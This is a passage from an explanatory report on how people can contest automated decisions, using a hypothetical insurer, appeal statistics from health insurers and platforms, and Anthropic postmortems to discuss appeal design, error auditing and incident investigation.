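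Finally, she needs an outside body, because otherwise the insurer makes the final decision about its own mistakes. Many participants wanted a third party to mediate, and one described "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". An outside body may also obtain information that an individual can't. In Arkansas, legal aid groups and beneficiaries sued the state over a scoring tool that had sharply cut home care hours. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), evidence disclosed in the case showed that the algorithm assigned too few hours and ignored specific conditions. The state replaced the tool in 2019 after losing in court.

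Correcting individual cases may leave a faulty system running. Over four years, Australia's "robo-debt" system matched welfare records with tax returns and automatically raised debts against people. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that a tribunal overturned debts because of systemic faults, yet the government kept using the system. The insurer should therefore send every ruling against it both to the handler who reopens the claim and to someone who can pause the workflow.

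### What is a good ground for an appeal?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) judges a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it uses a model to estimate the probability of repayment from an applicant's data and approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The decision is epistemically wrong if the applicant's true data would put her on the other side of the threshold. A rejection is normatively wrong if she would have repaid, whatever her data suggested. The paper identifies three grounds for reversing a decision.

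Wrong input values are the simplest ground for appeal. If the correct values would have led the same model to approve the loan, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Applicants usually know only the data they entered, but a lender may also have attached a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose showing people their data and giving them "what-if access", which lets them run a limited number of alternative values through the model. The insurer's customer could enter 4 May and see the recommendation change to "pay".

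Another ground for appeal is evidence that the model did not use and that outweighs the rest. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history of her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given the text alone, but not once the school has seen the drafts. The paper proves that an ideal predictor with extra information makes, on average, no more mistakes than one without it. This result gives appeals only limited support, because a customer will mostly send documents that help her. A reviewer can reduce this problem by checking with the airline. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides have opposing interests, as an insurer and a claimant often do.

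The least familiar ground is that equally good models disagree about the person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, so the same process could have produced many models with similar accuracy. Suppose a lender trains ten of them, and seven would refuse an applicant while three would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten are wrong about her. In general, for a model picked at random from such a group,

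*chance of error* ≥ the smaller of *share that approve* and *share that refuse*.

Here the chance is at least 30%. The result assumes that her data are correct and that the lender had no good reason to prefer the model it used. It also doesn't show which side is wrong, so it is a strong reason for a person to review the case but a weak one for reversing the decision automatically. The insurer buys its language model and can't train ten versions, but it could run a disputed claim through several prompts that did equally well in testing.

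None of the three grounds lets an applicant challenge the lender's rules themselves. But she may think a rule is unfair, for example because it penalises her neighbourhood. The paper deliberately leaves ethical objections aside, but an appeal form should have room for them.

### How far does "if your income had been higher" help?

The EU's highest court has suggested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in someone's data that would have reversed the decision. Such an explanation works for the misread date because it happens to mention the input that was wrong.

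*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts or income is wrong. If the bank tells her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she can work out that she already meets it. But a larger deposit might also have changed the decision, and an explanation that mentions only the deposit would lead her to save more rather than dispute the record. Many counterfactual explanations can be true of one decision, and the bank chooses which to give her. It may prefer one that doesn't help her find its error.

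Discrimination is even harder to detect this way. An applicant who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she were white or if she were a man, but offered one if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes to *k* characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 2^*k* − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Advice on how to succeed next time won't reveal discrimination either, because it covers things she can change, not her race or age.

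Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic. They also examine LIME, which estimates whether each input pushed the result up or down in similar cases, and Anchors, which finds a set of facts that was nearly always enough to produce the result. Explanations from either method can conflict with common sense, for instance by suggesting that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. They prove that even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong about some case close to the applicant's, so the model may still be right about the applicant's own case.

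The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they apply different standards. Huang and Grote ask for enough evidence to justify a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote also count discrimination as a ground for contesting a decision. An applicant who would have been offered an interview had she been white has reason to contest her rejection, however accurate the model is. An appeals desk should accept appeals that meet the lower standard, since the review is meant to determine whether the decision was wrong.

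Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Reports from earlier jobs indicated that his condition hadn't affected his work. Behm could have asked whether a better test score would have got him an interview, but he might not have realised that the test mattered. For wrong inputs, Huang and Grote recommend simply showing people their record and asking whether it is correct. An insurer can do that at almost no cost by listing the dates, amount and reason as the model read them.

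Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the decisions of a welfare-fraud detection system. They analysed what the counsellors needed to know, turned this into requirements, then built and evaluated rough and detailed versions of the interface. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short, plain explanations that took account of how the news might affect a client. The explanations could help counsellors find reasons to contest a decision, but human intervention remained crucial.

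People need help with appeals even when no algorithm is involved. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research into how marginalised communities deal with denials of housing assistance. The researchers found that lawyers and charity workers helped people overcome significant barriers to contesting decisions. An insurer could at least let a relative or adviser handle the appeal.

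### Does the right to appeal make a decision feel fair?

Having an appeal route helps, according to an experiment in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), but people may still feel that they have no say. The analysis covered 267 people who had read online about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Each participant saw one of 24 versions of the story, which varied in whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the decision, and whether a member of staff checked the system's low-confidence decisions. The versions also differed in whether Kim had no appeal, could send objections and new information to the same system, or could ask a different person for a new decision based on the original information.

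Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as fairer, and both types of appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect. The average rating of how much of a voice Kim had, on a scale from −3 to 3, was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 for an appeal with new information and −0.65 for an appeal with a new reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also negative in all three groups.

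These low ratings may partly reflect how limited the appeals were. Neither appeal combined new evidence with a new reviewer, so the experiment didn't test the fuller route described above. Participants also spent only about eight minutes on a hypothetical rejection of someone else. In written comments, 47 of them wanted a way to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person, which suggests a phone call might help more than another form.

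Yurrita and colleagues report, however, that none of the appeal designs in an earlier experiment on content moderation (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020) made people see the process as fairer. Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of whether an appeal works, because an insurer could train its staff to listen sympathetically and still uphold every wrong decline.

### Matching the route to the stakes

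A full appeal over every bad chatbot answer would be absurd, so the insurer could offer routes of increasing weight.

| What went wrong | Route | Who deals with it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer is unclear or looks wrong | Ask again or flag the answer | The chatbot; staff read the flags | An immediate reply; flags read within a day |
| A decision uses a wrong fact | Correct the fact and run the decision again | Software, then a handler if the result is still a decline | One day |
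| The customer disputes a small decline | Short review | A handler | Three days |
| The decision involves a large claim, a cancelled policy or suspected fraud | Formal appeal with all the parts above | A reviewer who did not make the first decision | Two weeks, or sooner if urgent |

Asking again is suitable for information but not for decisions. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so if customers could resubmit a declined claim unchanged, the most persistent would have the best chance of being paid. Resubmitting should require a corrected fact or a new document. Flagging an answer doesn't reverse a decision, and the page should make that clear, or a customer may think she has appealed.

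Suppose 300 customers a month contest a decision, and a formal appeal takes 45 minutes. Handling every case that way takes 225 hours a month, or the work of one and a half full-time reviewers. If each case starts with a five-minute check of the facts and this settles 120 of them, the total falls to 160 hours. The insurer needs more staff either way, because its two handlers already spend all their time on exceptions.

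The amount of money is only a rough guide to the stakes, because a stranded customer may need $150 for tonight's hotel room. Customers should be able to go straight to a formal appeal, and the deadline should run from their first complaint, so that the lighter steps don't become a way to wear people down.

### Cost, delay and abuse

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive, since a lender would have to train several models, keep responding to new evidence and perhaps expose company secrets. They reply that people can't use a right to contest without the information these proposals would provide, and that perhaps an organisation that can't provide it shouldn't automate the decision. This is a fair challenge to a lender that refuses to show people their own data, but a less convincing argument for training ten models, because correcting the data and accepting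 new evidence would probably resolve many disputes for much less money.

At the insurer's usual rate of $8 for 12 minutes, a 45-minute appeal costs $30. If a wrong decline costs $200, the appeal pays for itself when it has more than a 15% chance of correcting one. Only 10% of all declines are wrong, but the share is probably higher among customers who appeal. A 12-minute review needs only a 4% chance, which is another reason to try the lighter route first. The calculation leaves out the customer's legal rights, and an insurer can't refuse a legally required review on the grounds that it would lose money.

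Delay is a weaker objection to an appeal route. In the loan experiment, 47 participants mentioned speed as an advantage of not involving people. Anyone who accepts the first decision still gets that speed, and those who appeal have chosen to wait.

A better objection is that appeals make customers do the organisation's quality control. The people interviewed about holiday rentals broadly agreed that correcting an AI's mistakes wasn't their responsibility. *Conceptualising Contestability* similarly argues that an appeal should be the last line of defence. One interviewee proposed that the city contact people and discuss its reasons with them before sending any warning. The insurer could similarly text customers before declining a claim, for example to ask, "We read your trip as starting on 5 April. Is that right?"

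Some people will abuse the appeal route. Huang and Grote warn that applicants who learn how a model decides can adjust their details to suit it, and that already privileged people are best placed to do so. Repeated questions can also let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Limiting the number of questions reduces these risks but gives honest people fewer chances to find an error. The insurer could require a document for any correction that changes the result, and allow a second appeal only with new evidence.

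### Can an AI system judge appeals?

An AI judge would be inexpensive and quick, and it could treat similar appeals more consistently than two tired handlers. The main danger is that it may repeat the first system's mistake, as any second check by a similar model may, and then give written reasons defending that mistake.

People generally prefer human reviewers, though not necessarily because they expect more accurate decisions. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people see a human as easier to influence and so more likely to give them a favourable result. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. In interviews about holiday rentals, participants thought an AI reviewer couldn't change the result, while a person could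 deal with unclear cases.

The loan experiment gives AI reviewers slightly more support. Participants rated the procedure about equally fair whether the same system reconsidered Kim's application with new information or a different person decided it from scratch. In half of the versions with the system, a member of staff also oversaw its low-confidence decisions. An exploratory analysis found a difference in how ethical the procedure seemed to participants, which Yurrita and colleagues take as a possible sign that people want a human involved in the review. These results don't measure whether an AI reviewer would decide more appeals correctly.

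A reasonable compromise is to let software grant an appeal but never refuse one. When a customer corrects her travel date and the booking record matches, ordinary software can approve the claim within seconds. Everything else goes to a person, who may use AI to find documents but makes the decision personally. This fits the Digital Services Act's rule against fully automated complaint handling, provided that qualified staff supervise the automatic approvals. Fraudsters would soon learn that the software cannot refuse an appeal, so the insurer should cap the amount the software can approve and have handlers check a random sample of its approvals.

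## Do appeals find and correct the errors?

Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 2,000 declined customers appeal in one month, and 60 of them win. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the insurer changes in the customer's favour, is 60%. But the insurer should have paid only 200 of the 2,000 customers, so 10% of declines are wrong, far fewer than the overturn rate might suggest. The appeals correct 60 of those 200 errors and miss the other 140. They also miss all 200 wrong payments, because customers have no reason to complain about being paid. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they correct only 60 of the month's 400 errors, or 15%.

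### Why an overturn rate isn't an error rate

People with a good case are more likely to appeal. Here 60 of the 200 wrongly declined customers appealed (30%), compared with 40 of the 1,800 rightly declined ones (2.2%). If reviewers make no mistakes,

*wins* / *losses* = (*wrong declines* / *right declines*) × (*appeal rate of the wrongly declined* / *appeal rate of the rightly declined*).

The first ratio on the right is 1 to 9 and the second is 13.5. Their product is 1.5, or 60 wins to 40 losses. The overturn rate would equal the error rate only if both groups were equally likely to appeal.

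In practice the insurer doesn't know either appeal rate. It learns from the appeals that 60 declines were wrong and 40 were right, but not how many of the other 1,900 were wrong. The true error rate could be as low as 3%, if none of those 1,900 were wrong, or as high as 98%, if all of them were.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 7.7% of requests (4.1 million) in full or in part in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

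Insurers reversed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the denials, so the appeal figures don't show how many of those were wrong. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. In that case, the insurer might have applied its rules correctly both times, though the patient still had to wait.

Figures from traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, show how much the success rate can depend on who appeals. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed equipment denials, although the two services also differ in other ways.

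The rules for appeals matter too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but only 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. One insurer, Centene, overturned more than 90% in the first market and 54% in the second. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. (The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it doesn't show a fall from the previous year's 80.7%.)

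Insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures don't isolate its effect because the totals insurers submit for decisions, appeals and outcomes don't identify which decisions involved AI. A class action filed in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of wrongly denying care with an algorithm called nH Predict. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, the company replies that the tool only advises the people who decide. UnitedHealth also asked the court to limit what it had to disclose about the algorithm, but a judge refused in September 2025. The case may eventually produce evidence about AI's effect that the national statistics lack.

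### Social media platforms

Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts the number of reversals at nearly 50 million. For the second half of 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the very large platforms' own reports and finds a reversal rate of 39.1%. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, while Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. The analysis treats the reversal rate as the closest available measure of the error rate. The rate covers only contested decisions, so SHEIN's figure doesn't mean that 93.5% of all its moderation decisions were wrong.

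Few users go on to an independent dispute body. They filed 14,989 such disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The independent bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they settled, but that figure probably includes many rulings made by default. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers more than 10,200 decisions on disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as well raises the users' success rate to 88%.

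The centre also hears from people who reported a post that the platform then left up. A post wrongly left up is equivalent to one of the insurer's wrong payments, except that somebody has a reason to complain. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases, compared with 52% of the cases about removed posts. A platform that counted only complaints from people whose posts it had removed would miss the cases about posts it left up.

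Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a correction, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have complied. One photographer in Czechia disputed the removal of a picture from Facebook in December 2025 and got it back in March 2026.

### The Instagram bans

Since 2025, many people have complained that Instagram banned them by mistake, in some cases over alleged child sexual exploitation. The number of mistaken bans is unknown, and independent appeals to Appeals Centre Europe have done little to establish it. The centre received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts across all the platforms it covers. More than 5,000 were within its scope, but by the end of March 2026 it had examined the content in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those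 cases.

That 35% may be too high or too low for suspensions in general, because it covers only cases where the platform supplied the content. In most of the others, the platform said it couldn't find the post or sent something useless, such as the text of the user's profile. The user then formally won by default, which gave the platform no reason to think the ban was wrong. The centre also can't take disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so people facing the most serious accusation may not be able to use it at all.

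### Accounts banned by AI companies

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, equal to 3.5% of the bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to 10.6% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to 3.3% of the appeals. The overturn rate in the second half of 2024 was 4.2%, based on the figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

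Bans rose about eightfold and the appeal rate hardly moved, but the overturn rate tripled. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes. Reviewers may also have become more generous, or have worked through appeals left over from the previous period. Anthropic gives no reason alongside the figures. The low appeal rate is neither reassuring nor worrying, because somebody who runs thousands of fake accounts won't appeal each ban. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor guide to how many people have a grievance.

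OpenAI is harder to assess. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals and refers readers to separate spreadsheets, which cover only the EU. According to its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, users whose accounts the company terminates can generally appeal, and a person reviews the appeal.

### Who doesn't appeal?

Some people don't know they have a case, for example because the decision letter gave no specific reason. KFF's earlier research found that a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding terms their health insurer uses.

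Others decide that appealing isn't worth the trouble, and they may be right. A customer with a $150 claim who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning can expect to gain $15 for perhaps an hour spent finding documents. The same chance on a $3,000 claim is worth $300. Large claims will therefore be overrepresented among appeals, and an insurer that learns only from appeals may never notice a fault that affects small ones.

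The appeal process also prevents some people from appealing. Banned users can reach Anthropic's appeal form only by logging in with the banned account, so anyone who has lost access to that account can't reach it. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven languages, fewer than a third of the EU's official ones. Illness, a missed deadline or a bad experience with an earlier complaint can also stop people from appealing.

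The insurer can look for some of these gaps in its own records. If customers who write in Spanish receive 15% of the declines but file 3% of the appeals, it should find out why before assuming they are satisfied.

### Reading a high, low, rising or falling rate

Suppose the model's decisions stay the same, but the insurer adds a one-click appeal button. Now 250 people appeal and 100 win. The overturn rate falls from 60% to 40%, although the insurer corrects 40 more errors than before. If it had required a notarised statement instead, perhaps only 25 people would have appealed and 20 won. The overturn rate would have risen to 80%, with 40 fewer errors corrected than before.

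| Overturn rate | One explanation | Other explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many first decisions are wrong | Only people with strong cases appeal, or they send documents that were missing before | The share who appeal, and what changed the reviewer's mind |
| Low | Most first decisions are right | Reviewers approve whatever the model decided, or many appeals are hopeless | A second review of some rejected appeals |
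| Rising | The workflow has got worse | Appealing has become harder, or reviewers more generous | The number of appeals, and recent changes to the form or the review rules |
| Falling | The workflow has improved | Appealing has become easier, or managers are pressing reviewers to uphold declines | The number of appeals, and the time reviewers spend on each |

YouTube's low rate shows why the last column is necessary. The platform also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same half-year. Together, these figures could mean that YouTube receives a great many hopeless appeals or that it judges complaints too harshly.

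### Auditing a random sample

To measure the error rate, the insurer has to check a random sample of all its decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. If it draws 200 of the month's 2,000 declines and a handler decides each one again from the original documents, about 20 will turn out to be wrong. For an error rate *p* in a sample of *n*, the approximate 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

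With 20 errors in 200 reviews, the estimated error rate is about 6% to 14%, or between 120 and 280 wrong declines that month. That range is wide, but far narrower than the 3% to 98% range based on the appeals. The audit takes 40 hours and costs $1,600 ($8 a review). Halving the width of the range would take four times as many reviews.

The insurer needs a separate sample of payments. Since 2.5% of payments are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about five errors, and the range for the error rate would be about 1% to 6%. The insurer could pool four months of samples to get about 20 errors and narrow the range to roughly 1.5% to 4%.

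Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the results most when errors are rare. If auditors wrongly object to 2% of correct decisions, they add about four false errors to each sample of 200. The count of wrong declines then rises from 20 to about 24, which is tolerable, but the count of wrong payments rises from five to about nine. A second person should therefore check every decision that the auditor disagrees with. The auditor also shouldn't see the original decision, because automation bias would make them miss real errors.

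For comparison, in 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a review of a random sample of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. By KFF's count, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed that year.

An audit doesn't replace appeals, because the auditor usually works from the same file the model used. If a customer never sent her doctor's note, the decline may look correct until she appeals and attaches it. The audit also corrects few errors directly, because a sample of one in ten declines will contain only about one in ten of the wrong ones. It is more useful for finding patterns. If 12 of the 20 wrong declines involve dates, the insurer can search for every decline that depended on a date and reopen the wrong ones, including those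 of customers who never complained.

That search should also include people whose appeals the insurer has already rejected. OpenAI's status updates reported that a mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026 had been resolved, but a user was still complaining in a thread on the company's community forum called *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. Someone whose role is unclear replied that OpenAI may have processed the user's appeal before the wider fix. An account that remained suspended would probably need an individual review.

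### How long does it take to change a system?

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines what happens when people demand more than the correction of a single decision. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition". They added cases from two earlier studies and the news, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing new from further ones. The final 43 include cases about benefit cuts and exam grades, but also a dispute over a data centre and an open letter asking for a pause in AI development.

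Individuals usually acted after a personal loss. Public-interest groups supported them or acted for people whose harm was too diffuse for any one of them to sue over. Unions, professional bodies and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators were also challengers, since gaps in the law or a company's location abroad could leave them with little power to enforce their decisions.

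Most organisations resisted. Some denied responsibility, as Air Canada did by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Others denied the harm or played it down, tried to restrict who could challenge them and where, or defended the algorithm as more objective than people. Idaho's health department claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. Others conceded slowly or in part. Arkansas provided back pay to people whose home care its algorithm had cut, but resisted an audit of the algorithm.

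In the study's table, 13 of the 43 cases ended in the year they began, though three of those achieved nothing of substance. Another 14 took between one and eight years, ten of them no more than two. The remaining 16 were still going on in 2026. The coding is rough in places. For example, the table lists a wage case against McDonald's as resolved within a year, but the accompanying summary describes the proceedings as ongoing. All the cases attracted public attention, so they aren't evidence of how often challenges succeed in general, just as appeals aren't evidence of how often decisions are wrong.

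The fastest changes came when the harm was obvious, one organisation had clearly caused it, and a cheap alternative was available. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades in the UK, and after protests the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. The slowest case is in Idaho, where residents sued over the budget formula in 2012. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula and improve the right to appeal. In March 2025 a court held the department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The state still hadn't finished the work in 2026.

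## How is a failure investigated when the same input can give different outputs?

If an audit finds that 12 of 20 wrongly declined claims involve dates, the insurer knows where to look but not what went wrong. An engineer who reruns one of those claims may well get the right date, because a language model picks each word partly at random. The engineer therefore has to compare how often the fault appears under different conditions, which takes more runs and better records than investigating most software bugs.

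### The steps of an investigation

The first step is to preserve the evidence, which an engineer should already have done during the pause.

Investigators should then build a timeline that starts from the first bad case in the records. If the first wrong decline went out at 9:40 on Monday and the first appeal arrived on Wednesday, someone who starts from the appeal will suspect whatever changed on Tuesday, which can't have caused Monday's decline.

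The investigator then lists every recent change, including those that look harmless. Perhaps the insurer released a new web form on Friday, edited the prompt early on Monday and moved to a new model version on Tuesday. The new model version can't have caused Monday's errors. The form could have, even if no errors appeared before Monday, because few people may have used it over the weekend. The list also needs a line for changes the insurer can't see, because its provider may alter servers or software without notice.

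The fourth step is to rerun the affected claims many times. If the fault appears in a fraction *q* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a fault appears in 10% of runs, three attempts have a 27% chance of showing it at least once, and it takes 29 attempts to reach 95%. Lowering the model's randomness can make its answers more repeatable, but the insurer would then be testing a different setting from the one its customers encountered.

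To compare versions, the investigator runs the same claims through the old and new prompts and changes nothing else. Suppose 40 claims go through each prompt 20 times. If the new prompt misreads the date in 240 of 800 runs and the old one in 8, the edit is almost certainly involved. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

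*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

separate claims. A fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 claims per version, all with known right answers. Running 90 claims 20 times each isn't a substitute, because repeated runs of one claim reveal little about the others. (Running the same claims through both versions and comparing them claim by claim can reduce the number needed.)

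Ablation means removing one element at a time to see which matters. If Monday's edit added six lines to the prompt, the investigator tests six prompts, each with one of those lines missing. The results can mislead when lines interact. If two lines each cause the model to read dates in the American format, removing either one leaves the fault in place, so neither appears to be the cause. If the fault needs both lines, removing either one fixes it, so whichever the investigator removes first looks like the whole cause. Adding the new lines one at a time to the old prompt helps distinguish these cases.

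The investigator also has to count the other affected cases, and should separate the claims the fault could have affected from those it did affect, since the model will have read some ambiguous dates correctly.

Finally, the review names causes at several levels. More than one can be true.

| Level | Possible cause of the misread dates | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new line made the model read dates month first | Remove the line and rerun the claims |
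| Model | It picks one reading of an ambiguous date and reports no doubt | Try another model with the same prompt |
| Data | The web form lets customers type 04/05 | Rerun the claims with the month written as a word |
| Tool | The letter tool doesn't compare the date with the booking | Add the comparison and count the errors it stops |
| Organisation | Someone approved the edit without testing any ambiguous dates | Read the approval record and ask the people involved |

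The last row is easy to leave out because no rerun will reveal it. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes dividing causes differently, into system-related ones such as training data, contextual ones such as malicious instructions in the input, and cognitive ones such as misunderstanding a request. An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used to tell these causes apart.

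### Three faults that looked like noise

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code was getting worse. On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explaining what happened, why, and what it would change. The postmortem traces the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

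On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change. The cause was a poor trade-off, which a search for broken code would not have found.

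The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic decided to clear the older reasoning once. The version it released on 26 March also cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

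Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm this cause. The bug had gone undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

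The third change came on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the limits on 20 April. Anthropic says the line reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes. Such interactions make ablation results hard to interpret.

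| When it was live | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

These dates help explain why the reports at first looked like normal variation in feedback. On 1 April, a user who kept the default effort and resumed an idle session after lunch could encounter two faults at once. A colleague who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would encounter neither, and might reasonably have told the first user that nothing was wrong. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three faults affected people on the latest version, so complaints about work done in that period would need another explanation.

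Anthropic credits users with making the diagnosis possible, particularly those who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. A specific complaint such as "It forgets why it made an edit after I leave the session for an hour" comes close to identifying the cause, whereas "Claude got worse" could have had any of these causes, or none.

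Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also describes three overlapping faults, but these were in the infrastructure that runs the models. The first, on 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests were misrouted. Complaints rose that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change because it seemed so ordinary. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted, so the share of requests was a poor guide to how many people were affected.

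Rerunning the same request could be little help here, because once the wrong server had handled a message, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. A tester whose session began on the right server could probably have repeated a prompt many times without seeing the fault. The runs weren't independent, so the formula for repeated runs would have made the tester too confident that there was no fault.

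The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was solved. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and, after user reports, also rolled back the change on Opus 3. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back there too, as a precaution. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the list of affected models was still growing on 12 September.

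Privacy rules also slowed the work, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic's tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Afterwards, in 2025, the company promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of live systems. Seven months later its tests missed the length limit, although that was a prompt edit and the promises had followed infrastructure bugs.

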